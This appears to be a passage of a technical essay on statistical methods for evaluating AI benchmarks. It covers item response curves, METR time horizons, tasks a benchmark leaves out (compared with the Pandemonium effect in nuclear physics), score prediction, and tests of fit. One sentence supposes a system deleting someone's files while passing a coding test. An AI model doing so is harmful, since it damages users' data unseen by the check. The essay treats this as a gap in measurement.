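Σ [W ln(1 + e^η) − Yη], with η = a(θ − b),

where W is the number of responses from one system on one task, and Y is the number of passes plus the sum of the probabilities. For passes and failures alone, this is equivalent to maximising the usual likelihood. For probabilities it is not a true likelihood, but it still leads to the right curve if both kinds of response have the same average.

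In the simulations, each extra system with answer probabilities improved the task curves more than one with only pass/fail results. Adding many pass/fail systems to a precise set of probabilities could even increase the error, because the method weights every response equally. Retesting the same system reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add another system to the sample.

The main risk is assuming equal averages, which may not hold when a model reasons before answering. Takayama and Shimizu put probabilities from one public leaderboard and pass/fail results from another on one scale, and still found systematic shifts in ability between the two testing procedures.

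### Human time as difficulty

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. In its formula, which a methods note from METR (2026) sets out, a system passes a task of length t with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The difficulty is ln t and the ability is ln h. People's working times fix the zero and unit of the scale, so the ability can be interpreted outside the fit. At t = h the system passes half the time, so h is its *50% time horizon*. For another success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The horizon describes how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Here each system has its own slope β, whereas in the two-parameter model each task has its own discrimination.

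Version 1.1 of the test suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to 30 hours of human work. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. To get intervals, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample.

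A 50% point on this curve describes average success across tasks of that length, not the success rate on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is closer to the invented system A, which always passes or always fails a given task, than to system B.

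The same pattern appears in METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and followed the fitted curve. They refitted the results of 26 systems with a model that gives each task its own difficulty, partly predicted by human time, and lets repeated attempts agree more often than they would by chance.

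Their model also allows difficulty to rise with time at a varying rate. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted held-out results better than a standard logistic fit on all 12 of their measures. Oddly, their rescaled ability scores almost matched METR's published horizons, more closely than their own horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a sound ranking of ability even where their conversion into human hours is unreliable.

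### When systems pass the long tasks

Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, soon reached the ceiling again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because few tasks are long enough to show where the model's success rate drops. METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and since May it has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

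Near this ceiling, failures on very easy tasks can change the estimated horizon. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such short tasks, so even rare failures make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve falls below 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had included by mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

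The human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that look longest are probably too high on average. Correcting for this might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

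Other corrections have the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

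METR released a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks let the suite measure higher levels of ability, but it is harder to measure how long people take on them, and difficulty may not keep rising with that time as it does in the present suite.

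The same problem affects a separate test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly all of it, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only narrow the model's 50% horizon to between 8 minutes and an hour.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Few benchmarks have human times. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, which is also based on IRT. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is not tied to an outside measure such as human time, so it can include more benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

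The fit links benchmarks through systems that have taken more than one of them. Suppose each benchmark acts like one large task with a discrimination of 1 and a fractional result. System M scores 50% on benchmark X and 20% on benchmark Y, so Y is harder by ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.8), or 1.4 units. System N has taken only Y and scores 50%. Its ability is therefore 1.4 units above M's, and it should score 80% on X.

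If no shared system links X and Y, either directly or through other benchmarks, an evaluator could move all of Y's results up or down the scale without changing the fit. The link is also weak if the shared system scores near the ceiling on both. If M scored 98% on X and 96% on Y, the estimated gap in difficulty would be 0.7, and one more percentage point on X would double it. The forecast for N also assumes that X and Y measure the same ability.

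### When one ability is not enough

In the two-parameter model, a system with higher ability has a better chance of success on every task. Real systems often don't fit this assumption. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

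Luo and colleagues describe such differences by placing every model and question on a map and subtracting the distance between a model and a question from the usual ability and difficulty terms. A model does better on questions near it than its overall ability predicts. Many of the clusters on the map grouped questions by their correct answer. Questions about following directions, for example, formed one group when the answer was "Yes" and another when it was "No". Two versions of one model had almost equal scores on a set of joke questions, but one did about 30 points better when the right option was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

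Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from such tendencies. Two models were only 14 correct answers apart, but removing these gains and losses from their scores moved them hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. Ranks can change a lot when so many models have similar scores, so neither score was necessarily far wrong. The clusters were weaker when evaluators scored the text of each option instead of its letter, which suggests that some apparent differences in ability came from the scoring method.

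Task curves also change when the benchmark is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used just over 100 models to fit separate curves for each language version of two benchmarks. On mathematics problems in 11 languages, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty but only 0.1 for discrimination. Estimates from random halves of the models within one language agreed much better, so estimation error alone does not explain the result. The correlation for difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular questions rather than a uniform effect of each language.

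This matters for anyone who uses the curves to shorten a benchmark. On a translated test of general knowledge, Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the questions that carried the most information. When they chose by difficulty alone, the shortened test ranked new models almost exactly as the full test did. When they also used discrimination, the typical correlation between the two rankings dropped to 0.83. Discriminations that improve the fit in one language can therefore make a shortened test worse in another.

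Even in a single language, one ability may not be enough to describe a model. In the safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless ones. Averaging the two scores would give similar results for a model that refuses almost everything and one that refuses almost nothing.

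Hofmann and colleagues likewise got worse results when they used one ability scale for all six of their benchmarks than when they used a separate scale for each. But adding scales does not always help, since fitting several abilities per benchmark also gave worse results. The number of distinct abilities a suite of benchmarks can reveal depends on both its tasks and the systems tested.

The choice of tasks also affects what a single ability score measures. With known task curves, the two-parameter estimate depends on a system's results only through Σ aⱼuⱼ, where aⱼ is the task's discrimination and uⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A task with ten times the discrimination of another therefore counts ten times as much. Discrimination tends to be high for tasks that track the ability most of the benchmark measures, so a rarer skill may get little weight even if it matters a great deal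 to users. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, while performance on coding tasks kept rising. An ability score fitted mostly to coding results would not have shown that gap.

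## Behaviour that no task in the benchmark tests

An evaluator can correct for a benchmark having only a few tasks of some kind by giving those tasks more weight. If the benchmark has none, its results contain no information about that kind of task, and any figure for it comes from an assumption.

### Too few tasks, or none

Suppose 50% of the requests people send to a system are for coding, 20% for data analysis and 30% for handling email. A benchmark has 900 coding tasks, 100 data-analysis tasks and no email tasks. With one attempt per task, the system passes 84% of the coding tasks and 70% of the data-analysis tasks, for an overall score of 82.6%.

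That score gives data analysis too little weight. Data analysis makes up a tenth of the benchmark but two sevenths of the use that the benchmark covers. Weighting each kind of task by its share of use gives

(0.5 × 84% + 0.2 × 70%) / 0.7 = 80%.

This *reweighting* makes the result somewhat less precise, because the 100 data-analysis tasks now count for two sevenths of it. The standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points, and it would be above 4 points with only ten data-analysis tasks. Adding more of these tasks would lower it.

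Reweighting assumes that, within each kind of task, the benchmark's tasks are as hard for the system as the ones people bring. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions, so they may well be easier. An evaluator can test the assumption by grading the system on a random sample of real requests. With 100 real coding requests, an ordinary significance test would detect a drop in success rate from 84% to 74% about 60% of the time. The shares of use can also mislead, since usage records omit requests that people stopped making because the system kept failing at them.

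For email, the weight would be 30% divided by zero. The response matrix shows why no fit gets around this. Take the two-bin detector from earlier, whose columns are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), and add a third kind of particle that it never records. R gains a column of zeros, and the predictions become

ν₁ = 0.6μ₁ + 0.2μ₂ + 0 × μ₃,

ν₂ = 0.2μ₁ + 0.5μ₂ + 0 × μ₃.

Theories with μ = (100, 50, 0) and μ = (100, 50, 1,000,000) both predict recorded counts of 70 and 45, so the likelihood of recording 81 and 36 is about 0.0005 under either. The likelihood doesn't depend on μ₃, so every value of μ₃ fits the data equally well, and running the experiment for longer wouldn't change that.

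Low efficiency is a much milder problem. If the detector recorded 1% of the third kind of particle in their own bin, ten records would imply about 1,000 particles, give or take 300. A hundred times as much data would cut the relative error from about 30% to 3%.

Software may return a value for μ₃ even when the column is all zeros. Some programs leave μ₃ at the starting guess, and a smoothness penalty fills it in from the neighbouring bins. Either value looks like an estimate, although the data do not constrain μ₃.

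Tasks in the benchmark can also have side effects that it doesn't record. If a coding test checks only whether the finished program works, its results don't show whether the system deleted someone's files along the way. Adding more coding tasks with the same check would not change that.

### The Pandemonium effect

Nuclear physicists studying beta decay have dealt with undetected events that distorted the whole result. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino and becomes a different nucleus, often with energy left over. The new nucleus starts at one of many possible energy levels and releases the extra energy as gamma rays, sometimes several in a row. Physicists want to know what share of decays goes to each level.

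*Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (Algora, Tain and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. Germanium detectors measure the energies of individual gamma rays very precisely. For each level of the nucleus, physicists count the gamma rays that lead out of it and subtract those that lead into it. The difference is the number of beta decays that went directly to that level.

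Suppose 50 nuclei go to a low level and 50 to a high level. Those at the high level each emit one gamma ray to reach the low level, and then all 100 emit one to reach the bottom. The method subtracts the 50 gamma rays leading into the low level from the 100 leading out, and correctly assigns that level 50 decays. If the detector misses every gamma ray from the high level, there is nothing to subtract, so the method assigns all 100 decays to the low level. The total is still right and nothing appears to be missing, but half of the decays are assigned to the wrong level.

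Real detectors easily miss such gamma rays. A decay that releases a lot of energy can reach many high levels, each with many routes down, so any particular gamma ray is rare. Germanium detectors are also less efficient at high energies. Physicists call the resulting error the *Pandemonium effect*. They first described it in 1977, according to *The measurement and interpretation of superallowed 0+ to 0+ nuclear beta decay* (2013). *r-Process Nucleosynthesis* (2018) adds that it gets worse for more unstable nuclei. The detectors' efficiency was low but not zero, yet the subtraction treated every gamma ray they missed as if it didn't exist.

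*A comprehensive revision of the summation method* (2023) reports that the effect is still widespread in modern nuclear databases. When the data assign too many decays to low energy levels, calculations give too much energy to the electrons and antineutrinos. This biases predictions of the antineutrinos that reactors emit and of the heat from radioactive decay inside them.

Physicists sometimes found signs of the problem in the germanium data themselves. In one decay, they detected more gamma rays leading out of two low levels of zinc-62 than into them, although theory ruled out the ordinary kind of beta decay to those levels. The surplus had to come from higher levels through many gamma rays too weak to see. This check worked because physicists already knew the right answer for those two levels from theory, and evaluators seldom have anything comparable.

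The remedy was *total absorption spectroscopy*, in which a large crystal almost surrounds the sample and adds up the energy of all the gamma rays from one decay. The crystal cannot separate individual gamma rays as well as a germanium detector can, but their total energy shows which energy level they started from. *Future directions in nuclear β decay at FRIB and beyond* (2026) describes two such instruments at an American laboratory for rare isotopes, one built from a ton of sodium iodide.

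The new detectors still need a response matrix. Algora and colleagues write the expected record as d = Rf + C, where f is the number of decays to each level and C is the background. This has the same form as ν = Rμ + b, but here R also depends on the routes that nuclei take from each level, and physicists know those routes only in part. Algora and colleagues assume a set of routes, calculate R, solve for f with the iterative method from the section on unfolding, and fold the answer back to compare it with the data. If the two don't match, they change the routes and try again.

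How much the correction matters depends on what the data are for. *Total absorption γ-ray spectroscopy of the β-delayed neutron emitters 137I and 95Rb* (2019) examined decays to levels with enough energy to emit a neutron. It found that 56% of these decays in iodine-137 and 25% in rubidium-95 led to gamma rays instead, more than in earlier measurements. But using the new values in calculations of reactor heat and antineutrinos changed the results by less than 1%.

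### How far the missing tasks can move the total

When testing an AI system, the equivalent of a new detector is a new kind of task. Until someone writes one, an evaluator can at least work out how much the missing tasks could matter.

In the example, coding and data analysis make up 70% of use, and 80% of attempts on them succeed. If the system fails at every email request, its overall success rate is 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. If it succeeds at every one, the rate is 56% + 30%, or 86%. In general, if the benchmark covers a share w of use and the system succeeds at a share p of that, then

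wp ≤ overall success rate ≤ wp + (1 − w).

The width of this range is 1 − w, the share of use that the benchmark leaves out. Given the earlier standard error of 1.6 points, a cautious 95% interval would run from about 54% to 88%. Even with unlimited coding and data-analysis tasks, the interval would narrow only to 56–86%.

Reporting 80% as the overall success rate means assuming that the system is exactly as good at email as at the other tasks. If the evaluator is confident only that the system succeeds at email at least 40% of the time, and no more often than at the other tasks, the range still narrows to 68–80%.

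Testing a few tasks of the missing type works about as well. If the system handles 12 of 20 randomly chosen email requests correctly, the 95% interval for its success rate at email is 36% to 81%. That interval is wide for email alone, but it puts the overall rate between about 67% and 80%, ignoring error in the estimates for the other tasks. The first 20 email tasks reduce the uncertainty in the overall rate far more than another thousand coding tasks would.

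The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between systems. If a rival system succeeds at 70% of coding and data-analysis requests instead of 80%, it is 7 points behind on overall success before email is included. It would have the higher overall success rate if it were more than 23 points better at email. Whether that is plausible depends on what else the evaluator knows about the two systems.

A range for the average success rate can hide rare but expensive failures. Suppose a benchmark omits one kind of request that makes up 1% of use, and each failure on it costs $1,000, compared with $1 for any other failure. The omission widens the range for the success rate by only one percentage point. But if the system fails at 20% of the other requests, the average cost of failures could be anywhere from about $0.20 to $10.20 per request.

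### What the assumption does

Statisticians face the same problem when they count people who appear in no record. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) uses the example of civilians killed in the Kosovo war. Several organisations made lists of victims, but no list was complete. Statisticians use the overlap between such lists to estimate how many people are missing from all of them.

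Suppose list A has 100 names and list B has 80, with 40 names on both. Then 60 people are only on A, 40 are only on B, and the lists together name 140. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the number on neither is 60 × 40/40, or 60. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Odds of being on B, for people on A compared with people not on A | People on neither list | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
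| Half as high | 30 | 170 |
| The same | 60 | 200 |
| Twice as high | 120 | 260 |

Each row reproduces the recorded counts exactly. Lists might overlap too much because some deaths attracted more attention than others, or too little because the organisations worked in different towns. The counts cannot show which happened.

More lists don't fully solve this. With three lists, statisticians can see how two of them are related among people on the third. They usually assume that the relationship is the same among people not on the third list, but they can't check this because that group includes the people on no list.

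Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show this by splitting the likelihood into two factors. The first describes how the recorded people are distributed over the lists, and a statistician can test any model of this distribution against data. The second contains the population size and π₀, the probability of being on no list. To estimate π₀, the statistician has to assume how it follows from the pattern among the recorded people, which is called the *identifying assumption*. Models with different identifying assumptions can fit the data equally well but give population sizes that differ by any amount.

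They therefore advise statisticians to choose the link separately from the rest of the model, justify it from knowledge of how the lists came about, and check how much the answer changes under other links. If no link is defensible, they advise publishing no estimate. An evaluator without a good assumption can still report the range from 56% to 86%, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, whereas a population has no obvious upper limit.

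### Counting what has not appeared yet

Ecologists have a related method for estimating how many species they haven't found. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed many more. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name.

The researchers asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, checked the answers against reference sites such as Wikipedia, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then counted how many theorems came up exactly once (n₁), exactly twice (n₂), and so on.

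Suppose a theorem comes up λ times on average in the first batch of answers, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that it is missing from that batch but appears in a further batch t times as large is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding the second factor as a power series gives terms in λ, λ² and so on. Each of these, multiplied by e^(−λ), is proportional to the probability of coming up exactly once, twice and so on. Adding over all theorems gives an estimate of the number of new ones,

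U(t) = t n₁ − t² n₂ + t³ n₃ − …

For example, if 100 theorems came up once, 40 twice, 20 three times, 10 four times and the rest far more often, the first four terms predict 100 − 40 + 20 − 10, or 70, new theorems in a second batch of the same size. For a batch three times as large (t = 3), they give −330. The powers of t magnify chance variation in the counts, much as matrix inversion does. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, which multiplies the s-th term by the probability of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1). They choose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing each on held-out answers.

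The estimates changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). A larger share of GPT-4o's theorems came up rarely, which suggests that further sampling would produce more new ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding a half, two thirds or three quarters of the answers (t = 1, 2 and 3) and predicting how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The predictions came close. The totals, however, use t = 100, which they chose because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. The smoothing forces the estimates to level off. With k = 8, the weight on n₁ approaches but never exceeds 8 as t grows, and the other weights have similar limits. The plateau is therefore no evidence that a model has run out of theorems. The held-out tests support forecasts for up to about three times as many new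 answers as have been observed, but they don't support an estimate of the total.

Both the counts and the estimated totals also rose when the prompt was clearer or asked for more theorems at once, so the estimate covers only theorems that a particular prompt can elicit. A model might explain an obscure lemma perfectly when asked about it by name but never include it in a list, in which case the lemma has an efficiency of zero for the listing prompt.

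Within those limits, the method could be useful for benchmarks. An evaluator could sort 1,000 real requests into types and count the types that occur only once. By a standard result, that count divided by 1,000 estimates the share of real requests whose types are missing from the sample. If 30 types occurred once, the share would be about 3%. This helps to estimate 1 − w in the bounds, but not how well the system handles those requests. Testers could also record the kinds of failure they find and forecast how many new kinds another month of the same testing would reveal.

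### Predicting scores from other benchmarks

Another way to fill a gap is to use other systems' results. If systems that do well at coding have also done well at email, a new system with a high coding score will probably do well at email too.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a score. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest. It converts each percentage s to ln(s/(100 − s)), so that scores near 0 and 100 spread out, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts model m's score on benchmark b as

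average + offset for m + offset for b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where the two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the benchmark. The offsets come from averages of the known scores. The method finds the u's and v's by the same kind of alternating fit that Takayama and Shimizu use.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them, with a median error of 4.6 points. With five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. They also tested 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of the model's own scores, and the median error was 4.8 points. Half of the errors were larger than these medians, so an evaluator who needs a range should use the 90% prediction intervals BenchPress also provides.

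In the email example, suppose other models have taken an email benchmark and the new system's estimated success rate on it is between 50% and 80%. The system's overall success rate would then be between 71% and 80%, provided that the benchmark resembles what users ask for.

BenchPress needs other models' scores on the benchmark it is predicting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with results from at least eight models. If no one has tested any model on email, the offset and the v's for email drop out of the fit, just as μ₃ did. The held-out test is also limited to scores that somebody chose to publish, many of them from the models' own developers. Developers may be less likely to publish unexpectedly bad scores, and prediction errors on those could be larger. Running a random selection of the missing model-benchmark combinations would be a stricter test.

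Zeng and Papailiopoulos claim only that BenchPress predicts what the public record would show. They note that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data.

### Few independent dimensions

BenchPress works because scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, one of two factors tracks general capability, and the other separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. The two factors explained over 90% of the variation wherever a group of models had taken all the same benchmarks. But those groups were small. One had 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six models, so a few factors were bound to explain much of the variation.

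Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure the overlap with a single number, the *effective dimensionality*. They split the differences between models into independent patterns. If pattern i accounts for a share fᵢ of the variance, the effective dimensionality is

1 / Σ fᵢ².

The effective number of patterns in scores from six benchmarks ranges from 1, when a single pattern explains all the variance, to 6, when six patterns explain equal shares. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks and results for 4,576 models, the largest pattern accounts for 75.6% of the variance. That share alone keeps the effective number below 1/0.756², or 1.75, and the actual value is 1.7. Two of the six benchmarks, a set of reasoning tasks and a test of academic knowledge, correlate at 0.96, so an average of all six counts nearly the same measurement twice.

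Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks. BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding tasks, scored about 29, though only eight or nine of its patterns were stronger than chance would produce. A test of software calls with 20 official categories scored 1.5. Some of the lowest scores have a technical cause. GAIA, a test for AI agents, scored 1.2, but its data had only three rows, so it could not have scored above 3.

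The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Large models tend to beat small ones at everything, which makes scores on different benchmarks correlate positively. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) reports that a suite of 12 benchmarks had an effective dimensionality of 2.1 for all 295 models but 4.8 for the better half.

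Low dimensionality has two possible explanations. AI systems may really differ in only a few ways, in which case existing benchmarks already provide a good deal of information about untested behaviour. Or the benchmarks may resemble one another because people like to write the same kinds of questions. Both would produce the same table of scores. An ability adds nothing to the effective dimensionality if no task requires it or if every system in the sample has it to the same degree. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by writing a benchmark for something deliberately different and seeing how well the old scores predict the results.

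Wang tried a version of this with 12 existing benchmarks, randomly splitting them 500 times into two groups of six. In 92% of the splits, the two groups had different top models.

The halves agree fairly well on which models are strong, but not on the order at the top. On average, about 2.2 of the top five models on one half were also in the top five on the other, compared with 0.17 for unrelated rankings. The top model could change often even though the halves were related, because 148 models were competing and the best ones were very close. If the halves had been completely unrelated, it would have changed in over 99% of the splits. In a similar test, the two leading models on one half swapped places on the other 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

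### A bound larger than the largest possible distance

Wang also argues from geometry that benchmarks leave an enormous blind spot. The argument treats a capability profile as a solid shape without dents, inside a ball of radius R, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Two shapes can have equal widths in every measured direction and still differ in the directions between them. If every direction is within an angle ω (in radians) of a measured one, the shapes can differ by at most about 2Rω in the directions the suite can detect.

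For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang reports R = 5.05 and ω = 2.10, which gives 21.2. This is 123 times the gap between the top two models, and Wang concludes that no amount of further testing on the same benchmarks could settle a ranking between models less than 21.2 units apart. But two shapes inside a ball can never be further apart than its diameter, 2R, as Wang's own proof points out. The stated bounds exceed that limit for all three suites:

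| Suite | R | Largest possible distance, 2R | Stated bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 5.05 | 10.1 | 21.2 |
| 12-benchmark suite | 7.30 | 14.6 | 27.6 |
| LiveBench | 4.30 | 8.6 | 16.1 |

A bound above 2R carries no information, because it would hold without any benchmark results. The formula is informative only when ω is below 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. The reported angles also look wrong. A width is the same in opposite directions, so by Wang's definition ω can't exceed a right angle, or 1.57 radians, yet all three values are above 1.8. Correcting this would not make the leaderboard bound informative, since an angle of 1.57 still gives a bound of 15.9. The results of the random splits are unaffected because they don't depend on this geometry.

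In Wang's simulations, leaders changed 78% of the time when untested abilities varied equally in every direction, about 30% of the time when the variation followed the actual scores, and never when it all lay in one direction. This contradicts Wang's argument that leaders are least likely to lose their place when the variation is equal in every direction. The chance that untested abilities would overturn a ranking therefore depends mostly on how those abilities vary, which can't be determined from the scores.

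## Checking the fit and noticing when the response has changed

A forward-folded estimate depends on a chosen family of distributions, a measured response and a sample of tasks, and any of these can be wrong. The first checks need only a computer, later ones need new attempts and new tasks, and the last needs records of how systems perform in real use.

### Recovering an invented answer

Physicists often begin with a *closure test*. They invent a true distribution, simulate the data it would produce, and see whether their analysis recovers it. For the 200 programming tasks, an evaluator could take Beta(0.5, 1.5) as the truth, which gives a pass@100 of 89%. The simulation draws 200 success rates, makes four attempts at each task and adds grader errors. The evaluator fits the results as if they were real and checks whether the 95% interval for pass@100 contains 89%. Across 1,000 simulated benchmarks,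 well-calibrated intervals should contain it about 950 times, give or take 14.

The simulation must include every source of uncertainty. In the earlier grader example, with 500 test answers and 200 checked ones, the 95% intervals would contain the truth only about 85% of the time if the evaluator treated the grader's estimated error rates as exact. The closure test reveals this only if each simulated benchmark has its own random calibration sample. If the simulation and the fit share the same fixed error rates, the intervals will appear to have 95% coverage.

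The test so far has favored the fit, because the invented truth belongs to the family that the fit assumes. The evaluator should repeat the test with a truth from outside that family, such as the earlier model in which 20% of tasks are impossible and pass@100 is 77%. Plain beta fits to such data forecast a pass@100 of about 88% on average, and their 95% intervals contain the true 77% less than half the time. Their pass@10 forecasts are off by only about two points. A goodness-of-fit test would rarely detect the wrong family, since at the 5% level it would reject the beta distribution in only about 7% of the simulated benchmarks.

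An evaluator can't try every possible truth, but should include awkward ones, such as a benchmark with a single very hard task. A closure test also can't expose a mistake that the simulation shares with the fit. If both assume independent attempts, the test will pass whether or not real attempts are independent.

### Simulating the reference for a test of fit

With real results, the evaluator can compute the same goodness-of-fit statistic that physicists use, but the textbook chi-square distribution is often the wrong one to compare it against.

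As in physics, each fitted parameter uses up a degree of freedom. The numbers of tasks with zero to four passes must add up to 200, so only four of them can vary freely, and fitting α and β leaves two degrees of freedom. But this count can fail when a parameter has a limit. The share of impossible tasks, for example, can't be negative. If its true value is zero, about half of all fits will put it at exactly zero, where it doesn't improve the fit, so no single number of degrees of freedom is right.

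Small counts cause more trouble. An evaluator who runs 50 tasks 20 times each has 21 possible pass counts and, on average, fewer than three tasks for each. With one attempt per task the statistic becomes useless. If the evaluator fits a single success rate m to N such attempts, it always equals

−2N[m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)],

which depends only on the fitted rate. For 100 tasks it is 139 if the system passes 50 of them and 65 if it passes 90, however the passes are arranged. A chi-square table with 99 degrees of freedom would reject the first fit (p = 0.005) and make the second look remarkably good. Neither verdict means anything. It is better to group the attempts, for instance by checking whether tasks with a predicted success rate of 70–80% passed about three quarters of the time.

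Simulating from the best fit and refitting each artificial data set, as physicists do, solves both problems. For a benchmark, the simulation should also vary the grader's error rates and keep related tasks together. If the 200 tasks came from 40 software projects, five from each, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average score would be 1.8 times as large as for unrelated tasks. Ignoring this in the simulation could make ordinary variation look like a bad fit.

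A perfect fit can also result from faulty data. If an online service returns stored replies, as one did in Anand's test, the four attempts at each task will all pass or all fail. A beta distribution with α and β close to zero matches these counts exactly and describes a system that always succeeds or always fails on a given task, and only fresh attempts would show the mistake.

### Predicting results held back from the fit

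The simplest held-out test uses new attempts at the same tasks. For the 11 programming tasks that the system passed every time, the Beta(0.5, 1.5) fit predicts 33 passes in 44 new attempts (four per task), while raw pass rates predict 44. For the 98 tasks with no passes, the fit predicts that four more attempts at each would solve about 24 of them, while raw pass rates predict none. This test is enough to discredit raw pass rates, but not to choose between the two fitted models.

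Held-out tasks test whether the distribution applies beyond the tasks used in the fit. The evaluator should hold out whole groups, such as all the tasks from one software project, because a random split puts closely related tasks in both the fit and the held-out set, which makes prediction look easier than it is. Related systems should also be held out together, which is why Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, predicted each model family's results using only the other families.

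Whole benchmarks are the hardest to predict. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, and predicted each of these four from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor description explained 81%. Release date and model scale alone explained 46%, so an evaluator should check how much a prediction improves on this simple baseline.

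The advantage of three factors was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. A standard test for the number of factors also detected only one. Zhu points out that the two tests measure different things. A factor may be too weak to stand out from noise in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly. The predictors still included the other economic benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that academic tests alone can predict paid work.

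### Does a correction predict real use better?

By analogy with the bottom-line test in *Should unfolded histograms be used to test hypotheses?*, a correction is worth making if it predicts performance in real use better than the raw score does. An evaluator would record the corrected and raw scores for several systems, wait for results from use, and compare the errors. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are meant to represent, and nobody seems to have run this test on a forward-folded estimate.

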